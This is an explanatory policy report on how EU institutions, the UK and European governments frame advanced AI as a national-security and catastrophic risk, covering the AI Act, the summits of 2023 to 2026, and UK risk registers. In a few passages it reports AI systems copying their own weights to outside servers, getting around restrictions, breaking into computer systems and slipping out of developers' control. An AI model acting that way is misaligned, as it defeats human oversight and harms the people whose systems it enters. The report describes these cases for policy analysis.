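# How European security policy treats advanced AI: rival powers, policy tools and catastrophic risk

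## What do "advanced AI" and "national security" mean here, and who decides in Europe?

European governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI), buy it for their armies and test it for dangerous abilities. They once treated it mainly as a matter of markets, ethics and individual rights. Now they also discuss the most capable systems as a threat to national security, and some official documents raise the possibility of a catastrophe. In this debate, "Europe" covers the European Union (EU) institutions and the 27 member states, the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, and the European members of NATO, their military alliance with the United States and Canada.

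European officials are making policy largely about AI systems that other countries' companies control. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the research institute RAND Europe, put European models six to twelve months behind their American and Chinese rivals.

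### Advanced AI and what might follow it

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their expected successors. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper. Many policy documents use "frontier AI" for the same thing. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that counted as advanced in 2023 is ordinary now.

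Legislators needed a firmer definition for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which they passed in 2024 and amended in 2026. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, which matters if a model can do harm while it is still inside the company that made it.

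Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical further step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. RAND Europe's definition is less demanding and requires AI to match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. A system that matched human workers in almost any desk job, from tax law to military logistics, would come close to meeting both definitions. The difference matters when officials argue about when AGI will arrive, because a system could meet RAND Europe's definition and still fail at some things that people find easy.

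Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work, including science, military strategy and negotiation. A system that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An example would be a model that its developer tries to switch off after it has already copied itself onto rented servers in several countries. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which rules out a chatbot that merely misbehaves. In their account three things would have to come together:

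- The system would need certain abilities, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans.
- It would need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because someone told it to or because training had given it the wrong goals.
- People would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do serious harm.

Bengio and colleagues cite at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Experts disagree about whether such behaviour could ever grow into a real loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions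 that they stop directing events, even though no system resists them.

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or ruins people worldwide, up to human extinction. A nuclear war whose smoke wrecked harvests on every continent would be such an event, even if AI played no part in it. AI might cause one if, for example, people lost control of a very capable system or attackers used AI to help them.

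### National security, systemic risk and global catastrophe

Policy documents often conflate three ideas. National security concerns threats to a state. Systemic risk is a legal term from the AI Act. Global catastrophic risk concerns harm to humanity, whichever state it starts in.

The EU's Court of Justice gave national security an EU-wide meaning in 2020, in a dispute over French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store their customers' data. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou quotes the definition in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). It covers protecting the state's essential functions and society's basic interests, including by preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitution, politics, economy or society.

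A government that can invoke national security gains powers it would otherwise lack. EU law bars governments from making phone and internet companies store everyone's traffic and location data as a precaution, even to fight serious crime. But in Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted such an order where a state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be temporary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it.

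Systemic risk, by contrast, must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

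That definition covers dangers of very different severity. *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, lists biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and models that copy themselves, along with discrimination and disinformation. Its example of a chain reaction involves harm to up to an entire city, field of activity or community. A worldwide disaster would also fit the definition, but a risk can be legally "systemic" and be far less severe. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of AI on society at large, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy.

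An AI-assisted pandemic could be a matter of national security, a systemic risk and a global catastrophe at once. Suppose a terrorist group uses a general-purpose model to overcome the technical obstacles to making a contagious virus, then releases it in a European capital. This is a matter of national security because the attack threatens the population and the working of the state. It is a systemic risk because the help came from the capabilities of an advanced general-purpose model, and Recital 110 lists lower barriers to biological weapons as a concern. It is also a global catastrophe if the virus spreads across the world and kills enough people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

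Some of these labels would not apply if the story were slightly different. If the group had used a specialised biological design tool, the virus would have been just as deadly, but the AI Act's term would not have applied because such a tool is not a general-purpose model. If health authorities had contained the outbreak in one region, it would have been a national emergency but not a global catastrophe.

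Foreign control of cloud services, by contrast, is a matter of national security alone. RAND Europe estimates that Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent in the United States. If a foreign government ordered a cloud company to cut off a European country's tax office and border police during a diplomatic quarrel, the state could lose essential functions within hours. The danger would come from who owns the servers and whose law binds the owner, not from any model's capabilities, and it would not threaten humanity as a whole. An official who files both cases under "AI security" might conclude that European-owned data centres are the answer to both, although they would do little against the virus.

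### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how governments come to treat something as a security matter, a process they called securitisation. Critical Legal Thinking summarises its parts in *Key Concept* (2025). A "securitising actor", usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its survival. The thing under threat, the "referent object", is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a national identity or the planet's climate. An audience, whether the public or other members of the elite, must accept the claim. Its acceptance legitimises emergency measures that would normally break the rules, such as suspending civil rights.

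A declaration that the audience has not accepted is only a "securitising move". For example, a prime minister might tell parliament that a rival's AI could disable the power grid and that the country's survival is at stake. This would remain a securitising move unless parliament and voters agreed. If they did, the government could take over a private data centre or suspend parts of privacy law.

Buzan and his co-authors also distinguished securitised issues from political ones, which governments handle through normal laws, budgets and public argument. The AI Act is ordinary politics by that standard, because it went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, according to its preamble. On the 1998 definition, a speech that describes AI as a threat securitises it only if an audience accepts exceptional measures.

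None of this settles whether a threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking notes that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war. Buzan and Wæver were wary of securitisation because exceptional powers can escape legal control. Some critics answer that a danger as grave as climate change should get exceptional treatment, and people who fear an AI catastrophe can make the same argument.

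### Who holds which powers

The division of powers over AI in the EU depends on one sentence in Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*: "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 4 also provides that member states keep any powers they have not given to the EU. Intelligence agencies and armed forces therefore answer to 27 separate governments.

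The EU governs AI mostly through its power over the single market. Under *Article 1*, the AI Act's purpose is to improve how that market works while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU can require an American company to assess whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, because the company sells the model in Europe. But it cannot order the French or German intelligence services to look for people trying to build one.

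Several EU bodies share the powers that the treaties do grant:

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can also, under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, decide that a particular model poses systemic risk. Its AI Office does the daily work but is no independent regulator: in law, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.
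- The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, amend and pass the laws that the Commission proposes. On defence policy the Council decides without Parliament's vote and normally needs unanimity, so one government can block a decision.
- The European Council brings together the heads of state or government. It sets the EU's political direction and passes no laws.
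- The European External Action Service, the EU's foreign service, conducts diplomacy under the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy. It commands no national army or intelligence agency.

The member states protected their share of the powers when they negotiated the AI Act. Article 2(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company does the work. In *Recital 24*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the legislators justify the military exclusion by citing Article 4(2). The word "exclusively" matters because if an intelligence agency and an ordinary police force use the same system, the police use has to comply with the Act.

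It is unclear how broadly a government can apply the exclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2020 that the mere fact that a measure serves national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as exempting only what the state does itself, without placing duties on private companies. On that reading, the AI Act's exclusion is arguably too broad, and a future ruling could narrow it. She also points out that national security is hard to distinguish from everyday public security, and that a developer can hardly know in advance which of the two a customer's use will fall under.

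The UK is outside the EU and makes its own AI policy. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Security Management notes in *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. NATO's members agree by consensus on common defence plans and military standards, but the alliance does not regulate AI companies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states including the UK, is separate from the EU and has drawn up an international treaty on AI. The treaty also has a national security exception, although Vogiatzoglou notes that states relying on it remain bound by their other human-rights obligations.

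In the pandemic plot, the AI Office could ask the American developer for its safety tests. A national intelligence service would hold any evidence about the group, and its government would decide how much to tell its neighbours or Brussels. National police would make the arrests, and national health ministries would prepare the hospitals. British testers might know more about the model's biological abilities than anyone in the EU, because the UK has substantial expertise while similar capacity on the continent is "still emerging", according to RAND Europe. It also finds that many of the powers that would matter most, in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, remain national "without clear mechanisms for joint action".

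## How did European leaders come to discuss advanced AI as a security matter?

EU institutions first treated AI as a product that people needed to trust. In October 2017 the member states' leaders asked the Commission for a European approach to AI with high ethical standards. In 2019 the Commission's expert group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which called for systems to be lawful, ethical and technically robust. In a White Paper the next year, the Commission promised an "ecosystem of trust" but did not address military uses.

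Officials at the time worried about problems such as biased hiring software and street cameras that recognise faces. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act therefore borrowed from EU product-safety law. A company that makes lifts must show that they meet safety requirements before it sells them, and a company that makes exam-marking software would have to do something similar. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models.

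### Bletchley, 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the following months, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led public warnings about AI's dangers, according to eNCA's *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026). European leaders soon repeated those warnings. Speaking to the European Parliament in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement by researchers and executives about "the risk of extinction from AI". A month later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely".

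Sunak hosted a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU, agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration created no legal duties, but it made the subject harder for governments to dismiss as science fiction. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the summit led to the international scientific report that Bengio chairs.

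*Munich in the Age of AI* (Xiao, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the cooperation of this period mainly by rivalry with China. In this account, the United States and European governments needed a common position on AI, and a shared concern about safety helped hold their alliance together. This explanation fits the chip export restrictions that Xiao also describes, but it fits the Bletchley summit less well, since Sunak invited China and China signed the declaration.

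Agreement about catastrophic risk did not settle what to do about it. In November 2023, a few weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, the French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. They feared that binding rules would hold back European developers such as the French company Mistral. The negotiators kept some binding rules anyway, including those on systemic risk.

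### Paris and the British change of name, 2025

Two summits later, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce private investment in French data centres, and von der Leyen announced an investment programme for the whole EU. The focus had moved from safety to investment mainly because European governments worried that they were falling behind and the new American administration had no patience with talk of danger. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

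About 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vance had complained of too much caution, whereas a British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's office said it had acted in the national interest.

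Three days after the summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government gave these reasons:

- The new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
- The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
- Public confidence that the state was dealing with these dangers would help Britain to adopt AI and grow its economy.

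Kyle announced the renaming publicly, at the time of the Munich Security Conference, though Xiao describes it as quiet. He said that the institute's work would not change, and it had already covered biological weapons and cyberattacks under the old name, so the renaming was less of a move from technical hazards to threats against the nation than Xiao suggests. The government mainly narrowed what it called a safety problem, clearly keeping cases such as a model that helped someone make a nerve agent but excluding those such as a model that marked down female job applicants.

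### From dependence to loss of control, 2026

In early 2026 European leaders usually discussed AI security in terms of dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Xiao, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding report in late January that asked the Commission to assess and reduce dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and AI systems. On 12 February the EU's leaders met at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, described the day as a "strategic brainstorming on Europe's competitiveness" (Costa 2026, *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*).

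The Munich Security Conference began the next day. According to Xiao, von der Leyen told the conference that Europe must rely less on outside powers in digital technology, as well as in defence and energy, and Macron called for a "Europe First" approach to industries including AI. Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, asked Europe to build "hard power". Xiao traces these calls, which hardly concerned the behaviour of AI models themselves, to Europe's reliance on American chips and cloud platforms and to doubts about the alliance that had grown since Vance's speech in Munich a year earlier.

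European leaders began to discuss advanced AI as a security matter after a series of incidents in which AI systems got around restrictions and broke into real computer systems. Some American AI executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also called for slower development. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories held office in 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and cited the recent break-ins as a reason to act.

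The signatories asked companies to write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability. In the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre added that the most advanced models should develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them.

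Not every European official accepted this description of the danger. Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, rejected talk of AI escaping human control as an inaccurate account of how AI agents work (*EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it*, Daily Baltic, 2026). He described an agent as a program that uses a language model in repeated cycles to plan, act and adjust until it reaches a goal that people have set. In his view, trouble comes when people give the agent too much freedom or instructions that are too loose.

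Lepassaar's account and the Nordic appeal are compatible, because people can set a goal, give careless instructions and then find that they cannot stop what follows. But they imply different remedies. Better engineering and ordinary cybersecurity may be enough if the fault lies in careless instructions, but if it lies partly in what the models can do, someone has to test them before release.

Officials also continued to present AI as an opportunity. During its presidency of the Council of the EU, Ireland hosted an *International AI Summit*, which it billed as the launch of "European AI Innovation Month". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said there on 14 October that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times article *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).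 She was concerned that people might refuse to use AI, which is an economic worry as well as a security one.

### The Dublin meeting, 13 November 2026

In *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, Costa (2026) invited the 27 leaders to Dublin to discuss AI. He wrote that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The leaders had asked the Commission for an AI policy nine years earlier, so some headlines left out an important qualifier, "dedicated", when they called these the leaders' first talks on AI. Costa gave the rapid pace of AI development as his reason, according to the version of the letter published in *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

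Other events that autumn also made security hard for European leaders to avoid. *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes a run of hybrid attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Hackers had raised the temperature in supermarket coolers across Europe to 50 degrees Celsius, and a bomb threat had taken the Irish national broadcaster's live radio off the air for over an hour. In October the American company SpaceX had throttled the Ukrainian drones that rely on its satellites, which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. These events were reasons to want stronger cyber defences and European-owned satellites, but they had little to do with whether people could lose control of an advanced model.

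Carolan sets out a two-part agenda for leaders to discuss. One part covers competitiveness and AI sovereignty, and how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI. The other covers risks, safety and security, and what Europe could contribute to international cooperation on governing advanced AI.

Costa invited an outside speaker for each discussion. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, was to discuss how AI could strengthen the economy and how Europe could develop more of its own. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks, was to join a discussion about rights, jobs and security challenges. eNCA notes that Mistral had urged Europe to press on when American executives called for a slowdown. Hinton, by contrast, warned publicly about what would follow if people could not control AI, as Burne (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns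 humanity could be ‘toast’*.

Estonia and Finland had sent a letter asking the EU to "establish EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", one of the few specific security proposals made before the meeting. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also compared reliance on foreign AI to Europe's old reliance on imported fossil fuels.

The war in Ukraine took up much of the leaders' attention, as Euronews had predicted in *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026). The meeting's main decision was about who would represent Europe in peace talks.

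The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation on AI, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. But Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, found no new binding financing commitments. They cite a report in France's *Le Monde* that the Commission's plan for very large AI data centres was still stuck in negotiations over the EU budget. Neither account mentions agreement on the incident arrangements that Estonia and Finland wanted.

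The discussion of risk covered fundamental and children's rights, democracy, jobs, market concentration, cybersecurity and wider "safety and security implications", according to EconoTimes's summary of the Council's account, *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). Catastrophic harm could come under that last phrase, but the summary does not mention it. Costa said afterwards that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed", which was close to the Commission's language of 2020.

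Costa also said that the leaders would return to AI at Alden Biesen on 5 February 2027 and that AI's effects on society would be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year. In a speech in early December, reported in The Brussels Times article *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026), he listed security among the questions AI raised, along with democracy, privacy, employment and human dignity, and asked for a "human-centred approach".

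The lack of decisions is unsurprising, since informal meetings like this one are mainly for discussion. But on competitiveness the leaders left with figures and a proposed fund to debate, while on safety they had little more than a date for their next discussion.

### Four governments compared

The declarations of the past three years give a rough guide to where governments stand.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris declaration, 2025 | Call for control, September 2026 |
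|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed, as host | Refused | Not among the first signatories |
| France | Signed | Signed, as co-host | Not among the first signatories |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Finland | Not a signatory | Signed | Signed, as co-initiator |

Britain did the most to bring catastrophic risk to other governments' attention, and it has since increasingly described the danger in terms of national security. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by November 2026, when he attended a wider European summit in Dublin the day before the EU leaders' talks. He took no part in those talks because Britain has no seat in the European Council. It is unclear how far he has changed British policy on advanced AI.

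France has most consistently treated AI as a question of industrial strength. Macron responded to the Dublin meeting by calling for more investment and faster decisions, and he announced a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. He was not on the September list of signatories, which fits his emphasis on industrial strength since 2025, but this does not show that he opposed the statement, since it stayed open for others to sign.

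Germany's stated position has changed more. In 2023, under Olaf Scholz, it sided with France against binding rules for general-purpose models. His successor as chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed the 2026 call and so backed mandatory testing before release, though signing it does not commit Germany to any particular law.

Finland, a smaller state, was not among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, but three years later its president brought together leaders from Canada, Kenya, Singapore and elsewhere. Finland then worked with Estonia on a more specific request inside the EU. It has no leading AI developer to protect, and international rules would give it a say over companies it could not influence alone.

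### Exceptional measures or stronger words?

In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory, strong words are not enough to securitise an issue; an audience must also accept exceptional measures. The September call has some features of a securitising move, because people with authority declared that something of great value, human control over AI, was in danger and that industry and governments "must act now".

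The signatories, however, asked for testing, common standards, incident reports and a possible new international body. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines in much the same way. These measures would not require emergency powers, and the signatories did not ask for any.

EU legislation has, if anything, moved towards lighter rules. Carolan notes that the Irish presidency made simplifying regulation central to its programme, including amendments to the AI Act that critics consider too favourable to business. A government that believed it faced an emergency would probably not loosen the rules in the same year.

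The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security systems comes closest to an exception, but it reflects the treaty's division of powers, not any threat from advanced AI. Legislators also agreed it well before the incidents of 2026. When Britain renamed its institute, it narrowed the institute's focus but gave it no emergency powers.

By this test, Europe has adopted stronger language and some ordinary policy. The argument about dependence has gone further than the one about catastrophe because it is tied to budgets and industrial plans, but these are also going through normal negotiations. The audience is divided too. Mistral wants Europe to speed up, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency disputes talk of escape, and the leaders who heard Hinton in Dublin put off their next discussion for almost three months.

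## Which dangers do European governments name, and how seriously do they rate them?

Officials who write national risk assessments have to compare the danger of AI with that of a flood or a pandemic, while a leader can call AI dangerous without making that comparison. In some countries, the officials express the comparison in numbers.

Britain publishes two risk assessments. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a terrorist attack. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers slower problems such as climate change. The National Security Strategy of 2025 sets wider priorities and does not score risks. One of its three main aims is to increase "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", meaning those that Britain controls itself or that give it an edge over larger rivals.

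### How a risk register scores a danger

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The edition of July 2026 covers 95 risks, eight of which are scenarios linked to others. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out how officials score them:

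1. They write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that half the population falls ill.
2. They estimate the chance that the event will happen within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.
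3. They score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and the international order, and the most severe consequences drive the score.
4. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas challenge the results.

Likelihood also gets a score, from 1 to 5. A chance below 0.2 per cent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 per cent scores 2, 1 to 5 per cent scores 3, 5 to 25 per cent scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Both scales are logarithmic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so that very large and very small risks fit on one grid.

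Such a grid is based on the idea that likelihood multiplied by impact gives the expected harm. The British government plots the two scores without publishing their product, and uses both to identify the most significant risks. These include a future pandemic, which it rates as 5 to 25 per cent likely and catastrophic in impact.

The choice of period can change a score. An attack with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years, which scores 3. An accident with the same yearly chance has almost a 10 per cent chance over five years, which scores 4. Officials would presumably use the two-year period for terrorists using AI to make a virus, and the five-year period for an AI system escaping control because of a mistake in training.

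### Why the method fits a worldwide catastrophe badly

Suppose a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next five years and would kill 500,000 people in Britain. The expected number of British deaths is 50,000. Now suppose an AI catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in the same period and would kill everyone on Earth. Britain has about 70 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 70,000 in Britain and about 8 million worldwide.

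On the register's grid, both events would score 5 for impact, because the scale goes no higher. The pandemic would score 4 for likelihood and the AI catastrophe only 1. The AI catastrophe would therefore look much less serious, although its expected death toll is higher even if only deaths in Britain are counted. Deaths abroad would hardly affect the comparison, since the register covers risks to the UK and its interests.

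The figure of 0.1 per cent is also a guess that nobody can check. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, whereas engineers who estimate the chance of a flood have decades of river measurements. If the true chance were 0.01 per cent, the expected number of British deaths would fall to 7,000, while a chance of 2 per cent would raise it to 1.4 million and the likelihood score from 1 to 3. Officials might never choose a number, because they could exclude the event at the first step as a highly unlikely extreme.

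The method has a reasonable defence. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, government departments and local emergency planners use the scenarios to write response plans. No response plan would help after human extinction. The UK government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital with spare beds and protective equipment, for example, is better prepared for both engineered and natural viruses.

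But this defence applies to response and barely applies to prevention. Spare hospital beds don't stop a model from helping someone make the virus. A government that used the grid to set its prevention budget would probably spend too little on rare worldwide events.

### Where AI appears in the British assessments

British officials treat AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers. In the guide to the 2026 register, the government gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make easier to carry out. Officials responsible for each risk must show how AI and other chronic risks affect it.

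The UK government added seven risks to its National Risk Register in 2026, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats (Defence Online, 2026). One is a cyberattack on water infrastructure, in which attackers get into a water company's control systems and install destructive software. Recovery could take several months and people could die, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. AI might help the attackers, but the scenario would be much the same without it.

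None of the seven is an AI system that escapes human control. A member of parliament had asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment in his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact for them.

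A week later Kanishka Narayan, a minister from that department, answered a related question about preparedness. He said many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it, according to Parallel Parliament.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, lists 26 risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". Others that relate to AI are the dominance of global technology companies, disinformation, changing cyber threats and the expansion of engineering biology. The government argues that chronic risks are too systemic and long-lasting for probability-based assessments to work well. Its analysts instead gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. In one example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which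 locks a victim's files until the victim pays, while companies cannot find enough skilled staff to defend themselves.

This approach avoids false precision, but the label "chronic" does not fit some of the dangers well. The government defines a chronic risk as a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. This definition suits "passive" loss of control, in which people slowly hand over their decisions, but not a model that escapes over a weekend. Such an escape would be an acute event, and the public register has no separate entry for it.

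The UK government acknowledges that it leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public version of its assessment, so the classified version may include a score even though the public one does not.

Civil servants have also explored extreme outcomes without attaching probabilities to them. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) set out possible futures for policymakers, with a note that they were not a statement of policy. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the range. In the mildest of the five, AI progresses slowly and disrupts less than people expected. In the most extreme, progress takes off, the economy grows strongly, many workers lose their jobs and AI poses "severe risks". The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends such scenarios for exploring uncertainty, but without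 probabilities ministers cannot tell from them how much to spend on preventing the worst one.

### What the heads of MI5 and MI6 have said

The heads of Britain's intelligence services have discussed loss of control more openly. On 16 October 2025 Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. He spoke mostly about threats from people. According to Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), he said near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from hostile states were together forcing the biggest changes in MI5's mission since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

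He began his remarks on AI with existing uses. MI5 used AI to work more effectively, terrorists used it for propaganda and to study targets, and states used it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then turned to the "next frontier" and said MI5 also needed to study the dangers that might one day come from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control".

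McCallum said that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and referred to the dangers of hype and scaremongering, but he also said that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, according to LBC (2025). He announced that MI5 had begun to think about the problem, but did not say that such a system existed or how likely one was.

A year later, in a speech on 13 October 2026, he said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 had already caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. He also described AI itself as a risk, separate from what people might do with it.

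McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in the same speech (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). That week, OpenAI gave evidence to members of parliament about AI systems that had slipped out of their developers' control. The company's representative said "I cannot assure the committee" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave the strongest warning. Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reported that she spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI at a conference in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She said MI6 was tracking the risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. They might also use it to attack national infrastructure or the cryptography that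 protects the world economy, according to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026). Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reported that she thought AI could also threaten human control. She also blamed Russia for a fake transcript of a call between Burnham and Macron, according to Inquisitr.

These speeches are weaker evidence than a scored assessment. Intelligence chiefs know things outsiders do not, but they also have other reasons to speak publicly, such as winning support for a new centre. Metreweli's warning was also partly diplomacy, since she said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI.

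### Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark and the EU

The main German and French strategies list priorities but do not score risks. In its first National Security Strategy, from June 2023, the German government named cyberattacks and disinformation as threats and, having learned from its reliance on Russian gas, promised to reduce one-sided dependencies on other countries. In its National Strategic Review of July 2025, the French government's main fear was a major war in Europe by 2030 combined with hybrid attacks on French soil. Russia is a far more prominent danger than AI in both documents.

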